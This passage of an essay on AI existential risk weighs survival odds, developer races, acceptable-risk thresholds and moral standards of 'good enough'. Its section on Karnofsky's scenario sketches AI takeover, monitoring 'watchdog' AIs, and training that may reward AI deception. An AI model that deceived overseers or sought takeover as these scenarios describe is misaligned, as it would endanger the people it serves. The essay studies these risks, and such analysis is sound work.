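This can affect which project to choose. Suppose a pessimist is 90% sure that the problem is hard and humanity's chance of survival is 0.1%, but thinks there is a 10% probability that it is easier and the chance is 50%. Project A doubles the odds of survival only if the problem is hard, and Project B doubles them only if it is easier. Project A adds 0.09 percentage points to the overall chance of survival, and Project B adds 1.7, more than eighteen times as much. But Project A raises the average log-odds by 0.9 bits, and Project B by only 0.1. A pessimist who ranked projects by bits would choose Project A and neglect the easier case, where help adds most to the chance of survival.

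Yudkowsky had reason to distrust arguments that favour the easier world. He had met people who thought that since everyone was doomed unless their scheme worked, they might as well assume it would. He replied that people who do this once tend to do it again. If each convenient assumption has a 20% chance of being true, the chance that three are all true is less than 1%, and the person is now planning for a world that almost certainly doesn't exist. This is a good objection to pretending that the problem is easy, but not to Project B, which the pessimist prefers while still giving the easier world only a 10% chance.

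A defence of log-odds in the same discussion treated them as a short-term guide. A gambler who expects many more bets should not stake everything on a 51% chance of doubling the money, because losing would leave nothing for the later bets. For similar reasons, people with poor chances may do well to collect modest improvements that add up and avoid desperate gambles. On this view, the final aim is still a higher probability of survival, and log-odds are a way to measure progress until that probability starts to change noticeably.

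That division seems right. Even Yudkowsky did not treat all bits as equally worth fighting for. He wrote that he had worked hardest when survival looked about 50% likely, had partly burned himself out, and was now trying a little less hard. If he had based his effort on bits alone, he would have had no reason to slow down.

### What an unreachable bar does to people

Yudkowsky talked about dignity mainly for psychological reasons. People who aim at survival but expect to fail see no reward for anything they do. Some give up. Others protect their motivation by believing in plans that can't work, or by talking themselves into lying or worse for the sake of a small hope. He thought such schemes usually do harm and take effort away from people who could use an unexpected piece of good luck. He meant dignity to be a goal people could reach, so that they would keep working without deceiving themselves.

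Ladish accepts the aim of maximising log-odds but finds the word "dignity" depressing, because it suggests a dying patient who has stopped fighting. Ladish prefers a phrase from the card game Magic: The Gathering, "playing to your outs". Limiting the damage almost never saves a player who is far behind, so a good player works out which unlikely cards could still win the game and plays to be ready for them. Ladish says the strategy is the same as Yudkowsky's and only the mindset differs.

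Seeking dignity and looking for outs amount to the same thing if people count the bits correctly, but they invite different mistakes. Yudkowsky thought it more dignified for managers to hear a warning and go ahead anyway than for nobody to warn them, but a warning that everyone ignores may not make survival any likelier. Someone who wants dignity may settle for efforts like this. Someone looking for outs would more readily see that reaching 60 is no use when survival requires 90. But they may also start to believe in an out that doesn't exist, a danger Ladish acknowledges.

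Readers' reactions don't clearly show which phrase motivates people better. One reader said the idea of dying with dignity amounted to giving up. Another said the post had finally convinced them to work on alignment because they could no longer leave it to the experts.

### How far up the curve is humanity?

If the chance of survival rounds to 0%, a partial improvement is worth little compared with what the same effort would achieve if the odds were closer to even. In *Success without dignity* (2023), Holden Karnofsky argued that humanity has a better than 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover, even if the fields working on the problem hardly grow and make no surprising discoveries. He added that this is no reason to relax, since effort matters most when things could go either way.

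In the first stage of his story, companies build AI systems of roughly human ability, and making these systems safe may be easy. Models that learn from huge amounts of human writing may learn the idea of doing what a supervisor really wants, and a little further training may be enough to make them act on it. Simple precautions could help, such as AI "watchdogs" that argue about whether other models are dangerous, or repeated attempts to provoke bad behaviour before release. In the second stage, safe systems greatly outnumber dangerous ones. People use the safe systems to find an alignment method that needs few resources and also works for stronger AI, to produce a demonstration of danger that persuades governments to act, or to repair the security holes that a dangerous AI would exploit.

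Karnofsky admits that any of this might fail. He was describing the models of early 2023, which had learned mainly by predicting text, and guessed that later training would rely more on rewarding results, which is more likely to reinforce deception. But he thinks successful human projects usually look like "dumpster fires" up close. A badly flawed safeguard can still prevent harm, just as a bed net full of holes may still protect the person under it from malaria.

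One reader replied that success by luck seemed far-fetched. The companies that developed social media did little to prevent its harms, and people generally introduce new technologies without much foresight. On this view, a good future would take a large and unusual improvement in how people manage technology, not just the absence of anything going wrong.

Soares goes further, putting the chance of ruin from misaligned AI above 90% within our lifetimes, because he thinks survival needs many things to go right together. There has to be a way to use an early, safe AI to prevent later disasters, and a leading organisation has to know about it and accept it. That organisation needs enough time, and governments must not get in the way. Researchers have to notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it. Managers have to tell real solutions from fake ones under pressure, and nobody can leak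 the technology to someone more reckless.

If there were ten such conditions, each with an independent 80% chance, all ten would hold only 11% of the time. Soares knows that this calculation is too pessimistic, because the conditions aren't independent. A world competent enough to meet one will probably meet others. Suppose there is a 20% chance that humanity is competent and certain to meet all ten, and that otherwise it has a 75% chance at each. Each condition still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance of meeting all ten rises to about 24%. Soares would put the chance of the competent world much lower than 20%. He cites the US government's obstruction of private COVID-19 testing early in the pandemic as evidence of how officials handle a warning.

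Karnofsky disputes that so many conditions are necessary. In his story, an alignment method that needs few resources might make up for careless companies, or a strong set of rules might make up for slow research. Soares agrees that some conditions can substitute for others, so they differ over how often this happens. A reader of Soares also objected that listing the ways to fail does not justify near-certainty of failure unless one can rule out that the whole list is mistaken, for instance because alignment is easy.

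The two are closer than their tone suggests. Karnofsky considers three objections to his story: that AI may become far more powerful very quickly, that even human-level AI may need dangerous ambitions of its own, and that a few hostile systems may defeat many safe ones. He thinks each is less than 50% likely to be right. If each were independently 40% likely, the chance that none of them is right would be about 22%.

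Soares's figure doesn't make partial improvements worthless. At a 10% chance of survival, the most his estimate allows, one bit (a doubling of the odds) raises the chance to 18%. That increase would save about 650 million lives in expectation. The gain would seem negligible only if survival were far less likely than 10% to begin with.

But a good chance of survival doesn't guarantee that effort matters. Two analysts extended one of Karnofsky's scenarios about an invented company called Magma. One gave Magma a 25% chance of avoiding catastrophe and estimated that doubling the effort to reduce risk would change the remaining risk by only about 3% of its value, or roughly 2 percentage points. The other, more optimistic analyst gave it a 56% chance and estimated a change of only about 0.4%, or roughly 0.2 percentage points. These estimates are guesses, but T may depend mostly on facts about AI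 that available effort either can't overcome or doesn't need to.

Soares's list affects where people should look for improvements. Suppose survival requires ten independent conditions, nine with a 90% chance each and one with a 1% chance. The chance of survival is then about 0.39%. Making one of the nine certain raises it to 0.43%, while raising the tenth from 1% to 10% brings it to 3.9%. People tend to improve what they already do well, which in this case would barely raise the chance of survival.

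### Several developers

The same arithmetic applies when several companies build dangerous AI. Economists had usually added up the separate contributions to a shared good, but in *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983), the economist Jack Hirshleifer described two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the amount of the good equals the smallest contribution. If each household builds the stretch of sea wall in front of its own land, the level of protection depends on the lowest stretch, because the water comes in there. Under the best-shot rule, the amount equals the largest contribution. If several countries each send a spacecraft to deflect an asteroid, only one has to work.

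AI development resembles the sea wall if any one developer's system could kill everyone. Suppose that four developers have independent chances of 99%, 90%, 90% and 70% of building safely. Survival requires all four to succeed, and 0.99 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.7 is about 56%. This is lower than the worst developer's own chance. (It also covers only one round of development, and repeated rounds would add further risk.)

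| Change | Joint chance of survival |
|---|---|
| None | 56% |
| The best developer becomes perfect | 57% |
| The worst developer improves from 70% to 90% | 72% |

Perfecting the best developer adds about half a percentage point, while bringing the worst one up to the level of the middle two adds 16. The 99% developer deserves the most admiration when compared with its peers, and it may have done excellent work, but almost all the remaining danger comes from the other developers.

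The independence assumption can mislead here too. All four developers may face the same unknown difficulty T and differ only in the quality of their efforts. Everyone is then safe exactly when the least careful developer's effort reaches T, so the joint chance of safety is 70%. This is the pure form of Hirshleifer's weakest-link rule, which Hirshleifer (1985) writes as X = min xᵢ in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a correction to the earlier article. Perfecting the best developer now adds nothing, while raising the worst to 90% adds 20 points.

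People have at least some reason to contribute under a weakest-link rule, because nobody else can make up for what they fail to do. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer expected the least free riding in weakest-link games and the most in best-shot games. Their experiments, in which players moved one after another, strongly confirmed this.

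Uncertainty about the threshold makes the problem worse. In *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024) ran laboratory games in which groups had to reach a threshold without knowing exactly where it was. In some groups the contributions were added together, and in others only the lowest one counted. Uncertainty did more harm in the second kind, because the other members could not make up for one person who gave too little. AI developers may likewise face an unknown threshold and depend on whoever contributes least to safety. Unlike the players, they also compete for a prize, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats underinvestment in safety as a familiar effect of such competition.

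The situation is different if the first developer to build very powerful AI determines whether everyone survives. Its system might kill everyone before the others finish, while a safe system might help people prevent dangerous ones from appearing later. Survival then depends on how safe the leader's system is, and what the followers would have done hardly matters. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes a model of this kind by Armstrong and colleagues. Each competitor chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. More safety makes it slower, so each has an incentive to cut safety, which encourages its rivals to do the same.

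With the same four developers, the chance of survival is 99% if the most careful one is sure to win, 70% if the least careful one is, and about 87% if each is equally likely to win. Shifting 15 percentage points of the chance of winning from the least careful developer to the most careful one adds about 4 points to the chance of survival. A careful participant could improve the outcome this way, provided it doesn't also make the others hurry. Extra safety can do harm if it makes a developer lose the lead. If one of the 90% developers is about to win but slows down so much that the 70% developer wins instead, the chance of survival falls by 20 points.

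Someone who wants to help must therefore decide which case applies before choosing whom to help. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models subsidies for competing developers and finds that the best choice depends on how their risks combine. Helping a developer that is much more safety-conscious than the rest often makes everyone safer, but helping one that is only slightly more safety-conscious can often be harmful. If "safety-conscious" means caring more about the harm from a disaster, it is often better to subsidise the less concerned developer, because the more concerned one then won't give up as much safety to keep pace.

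## How low must the risk be to count as good enough?

If someone says a company's plan is not good enough, it is fair to ask what would be. People have proposed very different numerical limits. The loosest below is just under 50%, and the strictest is one in a hundred million per year.

Estimates of the risk are much easier to find than limits on how much is acceptable. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that in September 2026 millions of people discovered that AI researchers routinely put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or more. These forecasts don't show how much risk anyone would accept. Surveys of public worry don't reveal a limit either. In the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, two-thirds of US adults thought advanced AI likely to cause "significant harm to humanity" if companies develop it without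 proper safeguards, but that finding doesn't show how unlikely the harm would have to be before they agreed to go ahead.

### From an even chance to one in a hundred million

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote *Should GPT exist?* in February 2023, while working on safety at OpenAI. In it, he defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He confessed that his own "might be as high as 0.02".

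In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson explained that the 2% was the risk he would accept, which some readers had mistaken for a forecast. He separately forecast about a 2% chance that the AI race would play a central part in human extinction, and a similar or higher chance that it would play a central part in saving humanity. Even before AI, he had thought the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century was much higher than 2%.

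These are two different trade-offs. One accepts a risk to gain knowledge, and the other exchanges one risk for another. In the second, 2% is not really a limit. Suppose that other dangers carry a 10% chance of extinction this century, and that AI would halve this while adding a 2% risk of its own. The total would fall to about 7%, so someone who cares only about survival should accept the exchange. That remains true until AI's own risk passes about 5.3%, which brings the total back to 10%. This is a counterfactual comparison, so the answer depends on how dangerous the world would be without AI.

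One of Aaronson's readers thought that nobody could reasonably put the risk from AI below 30%. If so, Aaronson's own limit of 2% should have turned him against the technology. Even that limit, which sounds shockingly lax, would forbid what the AI companies are doing if many researchers' estimates of the risk are right.

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematical statistician Olle Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. But nobody would object if the risk were 10⁻³⁰, which is far lower than the risk of crossing a street, so the highest acceptable risk must lie somewhere in between.

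Häggström considers a threshold of one in a million for the risk of human extinction from releasing a single AI model. With 8 billion people alive, that means 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". At Aaronson's 2%, the number is 160 million.

Häggström gives the 8,000 deaths serious weight but doesn't treat them as decisive, because multiplying tiny probabilities by vast losses soon leads to absurd results. Bostrom has estimated that 10¹⁶ people might still live on Earth in the future. If their lives count, the same one-in-a-million risk means an expected loss of 10 billion lives. With some of Bostrom's larger estimates, which include settling other galaxies, a risk of just 10⁻³⁰ means an expected loss of trillions of lives, so even crossing a street would be too risky.

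Häggström declines to name a limit on acceptable risk. He says only that his own limit is far above 10⁻³⁰ and far below the present risk, which he puts well into double-digit percentages, and that developers should have to show the risk is small before they release a model. Glass took the same position on pass marks, arguing that one can recognise a clear failure without knowing exactly where success begins. This position is enough to reject a 20% risk, but it would not help a regulator decide whether to approve a model from a company that had credibly reached 0.1%.

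In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, asks companies for proof that they can reduce the annual risk of losing control to one in a hundred million, which he says is in line with the requirements for nuclear reactors. If losing control meant that everyone died, this would be 80 expected deaths a year. The risk over a century would be about one in a million, so Russell would accept roughly the same risk from the whole industry over that period as the risk that troubles Häggström in a single product. He doesn't want companies to set such figures themselves, and NDTV reported that he has asked governments to set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence.

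Yudkowsky, despite his pessimism, sets the loosest limit. He has said he would accept a powerful AI with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, provided it could carry out some task large enough to change humanity's position. He thinks anyone who got this far could probably bring the risk below 5% with slightly more effort, since nearly all the difficulty is in avoiding near-certain death.

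Yudkowsky asks for so little because he expects that otherwise someone else's AI will soon kill everybody, and almost any chance of survivors would be better than that. He is saying what would be worth having in a desperate situation, whereas Russell is saying when a company may go ahead. Yudkowsky's figure therefore doesn't justify going ahead if a company and its rivals could all stop.

### Can economics supply the number?

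In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) derive a limit on acceptable risk instead of choosing one. They imagine a benevolent planner who can allow or forbid transformative AI, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. Without it, consumption grows by 1.75% a year forever. With it, everyone dies at once with probability p, and otherwise consumption grows much faster, by 30% a year in their main example.

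Let W₀ be total welfare without the AI, W₁ total welfare if the AI is safe, and p the risk of extinction, which counts as zero welfare. The planner is indifferent when W₀ = (1 − p)W₁, so the highest acceptable risk is 1 − W₀/W₁. In the main example, with welfare discounted at 3% a year, the highest acceptable risk is 0.28%.

That is less precise than it looks because it depends heavily on the parameter θ (theta), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

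| θ | Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 (the main example) | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

When θ is 1 or less, wellbeing can rise without limit as people grow richer, so a large enough gain in wealth justifies a large risk. At 0.7, in the same example, the planner would accept any risk short of certainty. When θ is above 1, wellbeing has an upper limit. The results for 1.5 imply that people today already enjoy more than 99% of the greatest possible wellbeing, so they have very little to gain by taking a risk.

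Growiec and Prettner consider 1.5 realistic and urge caution about the exact results. Estimates of θ come from ordinary economic behaviour, which is very different from a bet on everyone's life. The answer changes about 40,000-fold between the top and bottom of the table, so the method can't settle an argument between Aaronson and Russell. It does show that they might be disagreeing about how much better life could get.

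The discount rate also matters. In the same example, the planner would accept certain extinction if it came at least 196 years after the AI took over. At 3% a year, everything after that date carries only 0.28% of the total weight, so the two answers match. Anyone who thinks lives count equally no matter when people live will reject this trade-off.

### The same limit at every release

Häggström's second calculation covers repeated releases. If a 2% risk is acceptable for one model, it is presumably acceptable for the next one and for every rival's model too. If each release carries an independent 2% risk, the chance that humanity survives n releases is 0.98ⁿ.

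| Releases at 2% each | Chance of survival |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 35 | 49% |
| 100 | 13% |

If each release carries a 2% risk of extinction, the most the limit allows, humanity is more likely to be extinct than alive after 35 releases. To keep the total risk for 100 releases at 2%, each could carry only about 0.02%, or one in 5,000.

As with the four developers above, the risks probably aren't independent. If they all had the same cause, surviving the first release would be good evidence that we would survive the rest, and the total risk might stay close to 2%. But later models are more capable, so the safety of an earlier one is weaker evidence than it seems. The total is probably somewhere between 2% and what it would be if the risks were independent, which is still far too high for someone who meant to accept a 2% risk from AI as a whole.

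A limit is therefore meaningless unless people know what it covers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same point about forecasts, which are informative only when their time horizon, assumptions and endpoint are clear. The limits above differ on nearly all of these. Aaronson's covers a single bargain, while Russell's covers a year. Aaronson was thinking of existential catastrophe, Russell of losing control, and Yudkowsky of more than a billion deaths. A limit must also specify whom it applies to. If ten companies may each impose an independent 2% risk every year, the public faces a risk of about 18% a year.

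### How long should humanity last?

The chances of survival multiply across centuries just as they do across releases. If the risk of extinction is a constant r per century, humanity can't last forever unless r is zero, and it can expect to last about 1/r centuries. A 20% risk gives 5 centuries and a 10% risk gives 10, so halving the risk only doubles the time. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the risk would have to be about 1 in 14,000 per century.

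Humanity can have a good chance of never dying out if the risk of extinction falls fast enough. If the risk starts at 10% and halves every century, that chance is about 81%. If the risk stays at 10% per century, humanity has less than a 50% chance of surviving seven centuries. A slower fall may not be enough. If the risk in each century is 10% divided by the number of that century, so 10% in the first, 5% in the second and about 3.3% in the third, it approaches zero, but extinction is still certain eventually.

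The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), calls the goal "existential security", a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. This demands much more than limiting the risk from one technology or in one century. If a generation survived a 1% risk but its successors faced the same risk in every later century, they would last about 10,000 years on average.

David Thorstad, another philosopher, used a similar model in *High risk, low reward* to challenge the popular conclusion that reducing existential risk is overwhelmingly more important than anything else. Riley Harris has summarised the argument. In the simplest version, every century is worth the same amount, v, and carries the same risk, r. If humanity gets through the present century, that century and everything after it are worth v/r in expectation.

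Suppose people halve existential risk for this century only. If the risk is 20% per century, they add 10 percentage points to the chance of a future worth 5 centuries, a gain of half a century's value. If the risk is 2%, they add one point to the chance of a future worth 50 centuries, which is the same gain. The gain therefore doesn't depend on the level of risk. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only one century's value, which is large but not astronomical. If later centuries are better, high risk weakens the case for reducing it, because humanity probably won't survive to reach the best ones.

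The conclusion changes if risk can fall permanently. Many people who care about the distant future believe in a "time of perils", a fairly short period of high risk followed by very low risk. Thorstad examines three reasons for believing this and finds none convincing. The first is that humanity's wisdom may catch up with its power, but nobody has made that argument precise. The second is that richer societies may spend more on safety, but in the model behind this idea, danger comes from consumption, and new technology is a more plausible source. The third is that humanity may settle other planets, but this wouldn't help much against engineered pandemics or misaligned AI.

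A reader of the summary objected that Thorstad had left out the main reason people believe in the time of perils: very powerful AI could end it. Another replied that the idea of a godlike AI that fixes everything is popular in a few subcultures but unproven. Both seem right, and their disagreement directly affects how much risk from AI is tolerable.

Suppose humanity without AI faces a 1% risk of extinction per century, so it can expect to last 100 more centuries. A powerful AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone immediately, but if it doesn't, it lowers the risk to 0.1% per century, and humanity can expect to last 1,000 centuries. With the AI, the expected future is 0.8 × 1,000, or 800 centuries. A person who cared only about humanity's lifespan would take the gamble. If Thorstad's doubts are justified and the AI makes no lasting difference to later risks, the same gamble shortens the expected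 future from 100 centuries to 80.

Even if the AI would bring security, it may be better to wait. Suppose a century of further work would reduce the risk from 20% to 2%. Waiting would carry a 1% risk of extinction during that century, but the expected future would rise to about 970 centuries. Concern for the long-term future can justify a large risk, but only when there is no safer way to achieve the same security.

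### Limits in aviation, nuclear power and rail

Regulators have set limits on the risk of smaller catastrophes for decades. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists several. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents a safe landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is "broadly acceptable".

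Regulators derived the aviation figure from the accident record. Airliners had been having roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and about a tenth of these came from failures in the aircraft's systems, or one per ten million hours. The regulators then assumed, admittedly arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about a hundred possible failures of this kind, and gave each an equal share of that rate, which is one in a billion per flight hour. They recognized that the risks add up, so they divided up a total, which nobody has done for AI releases.

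In its 1986 safety goals, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission explicitly compared reactor risks with other risks. For people living near a power plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents. If ordinary accidents kill 5 in 10,000 people a year, the limit is 5 in 10 million. A parallel goal covers cancer. The commission also wanted the risk to society to be no worse than that of other practical ways to generate electricity.

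European transport regulators use a rule called GAMAB, from the French for "overall at least as good". It requires a new system to pose no more risk than the best existing ones.

All of these limits began as comparisons, but they still work as absolute standards because the regulators made the comparison once and then held everyone to the result.

The method is hard to apply to extinction because the limit depends on which existing risks are counted. Suppose that natural hazards, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, carry a 1 in 10,000 risk of extinction per century. By the American rule, AI could add at most 0.1% of that, or one in ten million. But if nuclear war and engineered pandemics are also counted, and they bring the existing risk to 5%, the limit rises to 1 in 20,000. People could then add more new risk because they had already behaved recklessly. Measuring from natural hazards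 alone avoids this.

Of these rules, GAMAB transfers worst to AI. An old railway is a reasonable baseline because it has a long record and passengers have chosen to keep using it. If the first AI model carried a 2% risk of extinction, every successor at 2% would satisfy the rule, and humanity would probably be gone after 35 of them. Ziosi and colleagues warn that developers measure added risk from many different baselines, including their own previous models and their competitors' models, so total risk could rise without anyone noticing.

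Limits on individual risk are also a poor guide to how low the risk of extinction should be. A one in a million annual risk of extinction gives each person a one in a million annual risk of death, which British nuclear regulators would find broadly acceptable. But ordinary accidents that pose the same risk to each person leave survivors who can mourn, learn and rebuild. This is the best reason for setting the limit on extinction risk lower than any limit on individual risk.

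There is no official figure for AI. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) reports that no major jurisdiction has yet decided on acceptable failure rates, and that some new uses of AI have no accident record from which to derive them. Companies haven't settled on a figure either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer 4% for setting a risk tolerance, because its framework refers to "acceptable" risk without quantifying it. Companies mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger extra safeguards. These thresholds don't specify how likely anyone is to die.

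*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) connects the gap to a question from the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr, "How safe is safe enough?" Starr held that the answer depends partly on what the public values, so engineers can't work it out alone. Where society has not agreed on how much risk to tolerate, companies can adopt thresholds that sound like established safety engineering but that nobody can check.

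Very strict limits are also hard to verify. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists studied whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They thought it very unlikely and the test went ahead, but Häggström quotes their later report as calling further work "highly desirable". A study with even a one in a thousand chance of a fatal flaw can't by itself establish that a risk is as low as one in a hundred million. With present knowledge, Russell's limit would amount to a ban on building such systems.

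### Do people accept risks at all?

In *Acceptable Risk* (1981), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues argued that the search for a universally acceptable level of risk is a mistake, because people accept options rather than risks alone, and each option combines some risk with costs and benefits. A risk is acceptable only as part of the best option available, so it can stop being acceptable when someone finds a better option, even though the risk hasn't changed.

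Häggström's taxi example shows why no single limit on the risk of jumping the bridge would be right in every case. Jumping at a 1% risk is insane when it saves five minutes. But if one passenger is bleeding to death and will live only if the car reaches the hospital in time, the same jump puts four lives at a 1% risk to save one, and the passengers may well tell the driver to go.

Fischhoff and colleagues were equally doubtful about using past risks as a guide, which is the approach taken in aviation and under GAMAB. People may have lived with an old danger because they didn't know about it or had no alternative, so a regulator who writes the same level of risk into a new rule may be mistaking ignorance or lack of choice for approval.

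The argument explains much of the disagreement over AI. Yudkowsky tolerates a risk of nearly 50% because he compares it with near-certain death. Aaronson found 2% reasonable in exchange for enormous knowledge. The argument also shows why it is wrong to call any figure acceptable when a joint halt might be possible. In the invented case above, 15% is the best the cautious developer can do alone, but it becomes indefensible once governments can reduce the risk to 2%.

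A fixed limit still has a great advantage, because nobody can get around it by leaving options off the list. A company that compares its AI only with a rival's assumes that someone will build one. The company also stands to profit from the choice, while most of the people who bear the risk never agreed to it. Those people have good reason to prefer a limit that doesn't depend on the company's account of the alternatives.

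British nuclear regulation combines an absolute standard with comparison by setting two limits on risk. Above the upper limit, hardly any benefit can justify the risk. Between the limits, the operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, so it has to keep looking for better options even after meeting the upper limit. Below the lower limit, regulators generally don't press for further reductions.

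### Is survival the right bar?

All the limits so far concern catastrophe. Bostrom's maxipok rule does too, since it maximises the chance of an acceptable outcome and doesn't distinguish between acceptable outcomes. The philosopher William MacAskill argued in 2025 that this focus leaves out most of what matters, because a future without catastrophe could still be far worse than it might have been.

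Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and that if it does, the future will achieve 10% of its possible value. The expected value is then 8% of the maximum. Making survival certain would raise this to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making the future as good as possible, with the chance of survival still at 80%, would raise the expected value to 80%, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as large.

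The figure is as low as 10% because the future could go wrong in many ways. Future people may mistreat animals or digital minds, settle on the wrong population size, or use the resources of space badly. If the value of the future is a product of several such factors, a poor result on any one of them makes the total value low. For example, five factors at 50% each give only about 3% of the maximum.

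This argument can also make a high risk of extinction look acceptable. MacAskill compares a guaranteed "common-sense utopia", with a hundred billion happy, free people, little suffering and a restored natural world, to a gamble with a 10% chance of the best possible future and a 90% chance of extinction within a few hundred years. Nearly everyone, including MacAskill, intuitively prefers the utopia, but he thinks the intuition is mistaken because the best future could be more than ten times as good. So aiming at a flourishing future can conflict with aiming at survival. Taken literally, it could justify a risk that Aaronson, Häggström and Russell would all find monstrous.

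A critic replied that if value is so fragile, fixing one factor achieves little because the others will still be wrong. Going from a ten-billionth of the best future to a billionth is a tenfold improvement but still a near-total failure. The largest gains would then lie in worlds where people tend to get things right once they are wise and rich enough, and in those worlds it is most valuable to prevent a catastrophe that would stop them from getting that far. MacAskill accepted this argument if there are a hundred factors, but not necessarily if there are five.

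The number of factors and the size of the gap between a good future and the best one both depend on unsettled questions in ethics. MacAskill may be right about where the most value lies, which is a reason for some people to work on improving the future, but his view is a poor basis for a public limit on extinction risk. People who disagree about population ethics, animals and digital minds can agree on a maximum probability of extinction, and a regulator can enforce it without deciding what the best future would be.

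## Do moral theories contain a standard of good enough?

A regulator can enforce a limit on extinction risk without settling what morality requires. But critics who call a company's conduct wrong because its plan isn't good enough are making a moral claim, and philosophers disagree about whether morality contains a standard of "good enough". Some hold that an act is right only if nothing better was available. Others hold that an act can be right without being the best available. Still others deny that there is any line between right and wrong, or say that what makes an act wrong is that it violates the rights of the people in danger. Philosophers developed these views mostly for choices about charity, promises and traffic, and extinction is a hard case for all of them.

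### The best available

Consequentialists judge acts by their consequences alone. Utilitarianism, the most popular form of consequentialism, counts everyone's wellbeing. Alastair Norcross's *The Scalar Approach to Utilitarianism* (2006) describes the traditional version, in which an act is right if it produces at least as much good as any alternative open to the agent, and wrong otherwise. This view, called maximising consequentialism, sets no minimum for how good the result must be, so if every option leads to disaster, the least disastrous one is right.

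This standard is also very strict. A developer that lowers the risk of extinction by five percentage points acts wrongly if it could have lowered the risk by six. Alexander defends Anthropic by arguing that the world would be worse without it. To show that the company acts rightly by this standard, a defender would also have to show that it could not have done more good with the same money, staff and influence.

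The usual complaint about maximising is that it is too demanding. Norcross discusses a doctor who hears of an epidemic in a remote village and could help only by risking death. Most people would admire the doctor for going but would not call it wrong to stay at home. A maximiser can answer that morality is that demanding, and that common sense has been badly wrong before, for instance about the moral status of women. Another complaint is that maximising permits too much. *Against Maximizing Act-Consequentialism* (2006) argues that the ends don't always justify the means, so an act can be wrong even if no alternative would have had better consequences.

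Risk adds a problem, because nobody knows the consequences in advance. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, imagines an engineer who lets a heavy transport cross a bridge that has a 50% chance of collapsing, and the bridge holds. If only the actual result mattered, the engineer would have acted rightly, and so would a company that recklessly risked human extinction but happened not to cause it. Maximisers therefore usually judge acts by expected value, the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities.

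Hansson thinks the common argument for expected value, that it produces the best results in the long run, is weak for rare catastrophes. If compulsory seat belts cut the expected number of road deaths in a region from 400 a year to 300, they will save about 100 lives a year, because there are enough accidents for luck to average out. Nuclear wars are too rare for that. This weakness matters little when options differ only in their chance of extinction, since the lower chance is better without any averaging. It matters much more for bargains like Aaronson's, which accept a small chance of extinction in return for a likely benefit.

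### Less than the best

Under satisficing consequentialism, which the philosopher Michael Slote proposed in 1984, an act is right if its result is good enough, even if another act would have a better result. The doctor may then stay at home. What counts as good enough can also depend on the sacrifice involved. If posting a box of tablets would save the villagers, the doctor has to post it. Critics of AI companies might seem to need this theory, because it makes "good enough" the test of right action.

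In *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, Bradley (2006) formulated several versions of the theory and argued that all of them permit people to bring about a worse outcome in order to prevent a better one. Suppose the limit on extinction risk is 1% and the actual risk is 0.2%. A developer then removes a safeguard, which benefits no one and raises the risk to 0.9%. A simple satisficer has to call the act right because the risk is still within the limit, even though the act adds 56 million deaths in expectation. Slote accepted that choosing a worse option for no reason can be rational, but few philosophers have followed him.

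Some satisficers answer that people may fall short of the best only when doing the best would require a large sacrifice. Bradley argues that attempts to build this condition into the theory fail too. In *Satisficing by Effort* (2011), Richard Yetter Chappell instead proposed limiting how much effort people are morally required to make, and requiring them to do as much good as they can within that limit. On this view, removing the safeguard is wrong if keeping it takes no more effort than the limit allows.

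This is an improvement, but the standard now applies to the agent's effort instead of the quality of the result. By this standard, a developer that has made all the effort anyone can demand has acted rightly even if the risk is still 15%, though its plan may be nowhere near good enough for humanity to survive.

It is also unclear how much effort to demand of a company. A limit on effort seems fair for the doctor, who did not cause the epidemic, but much less fair for an agent that creates the danger, profits from it, and objects to a safeguard only because it is expensive.

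### No line at all

Norcross thinks that maximisers and satisficers both make the mistake of drawing a line on a smooth scale. Suppose that people ought to give at least 10% of their income to charity. Smith is deciding between 9% and 10%, and Jones between 11% and 12%, a difference of $5,000 for each. Only Smith's choice crosses the line, but the extra $5,000 would help the poor just as much whoever gave it. A utilitarian should therefore be equally keen to persuade either of them to give the larger amount.

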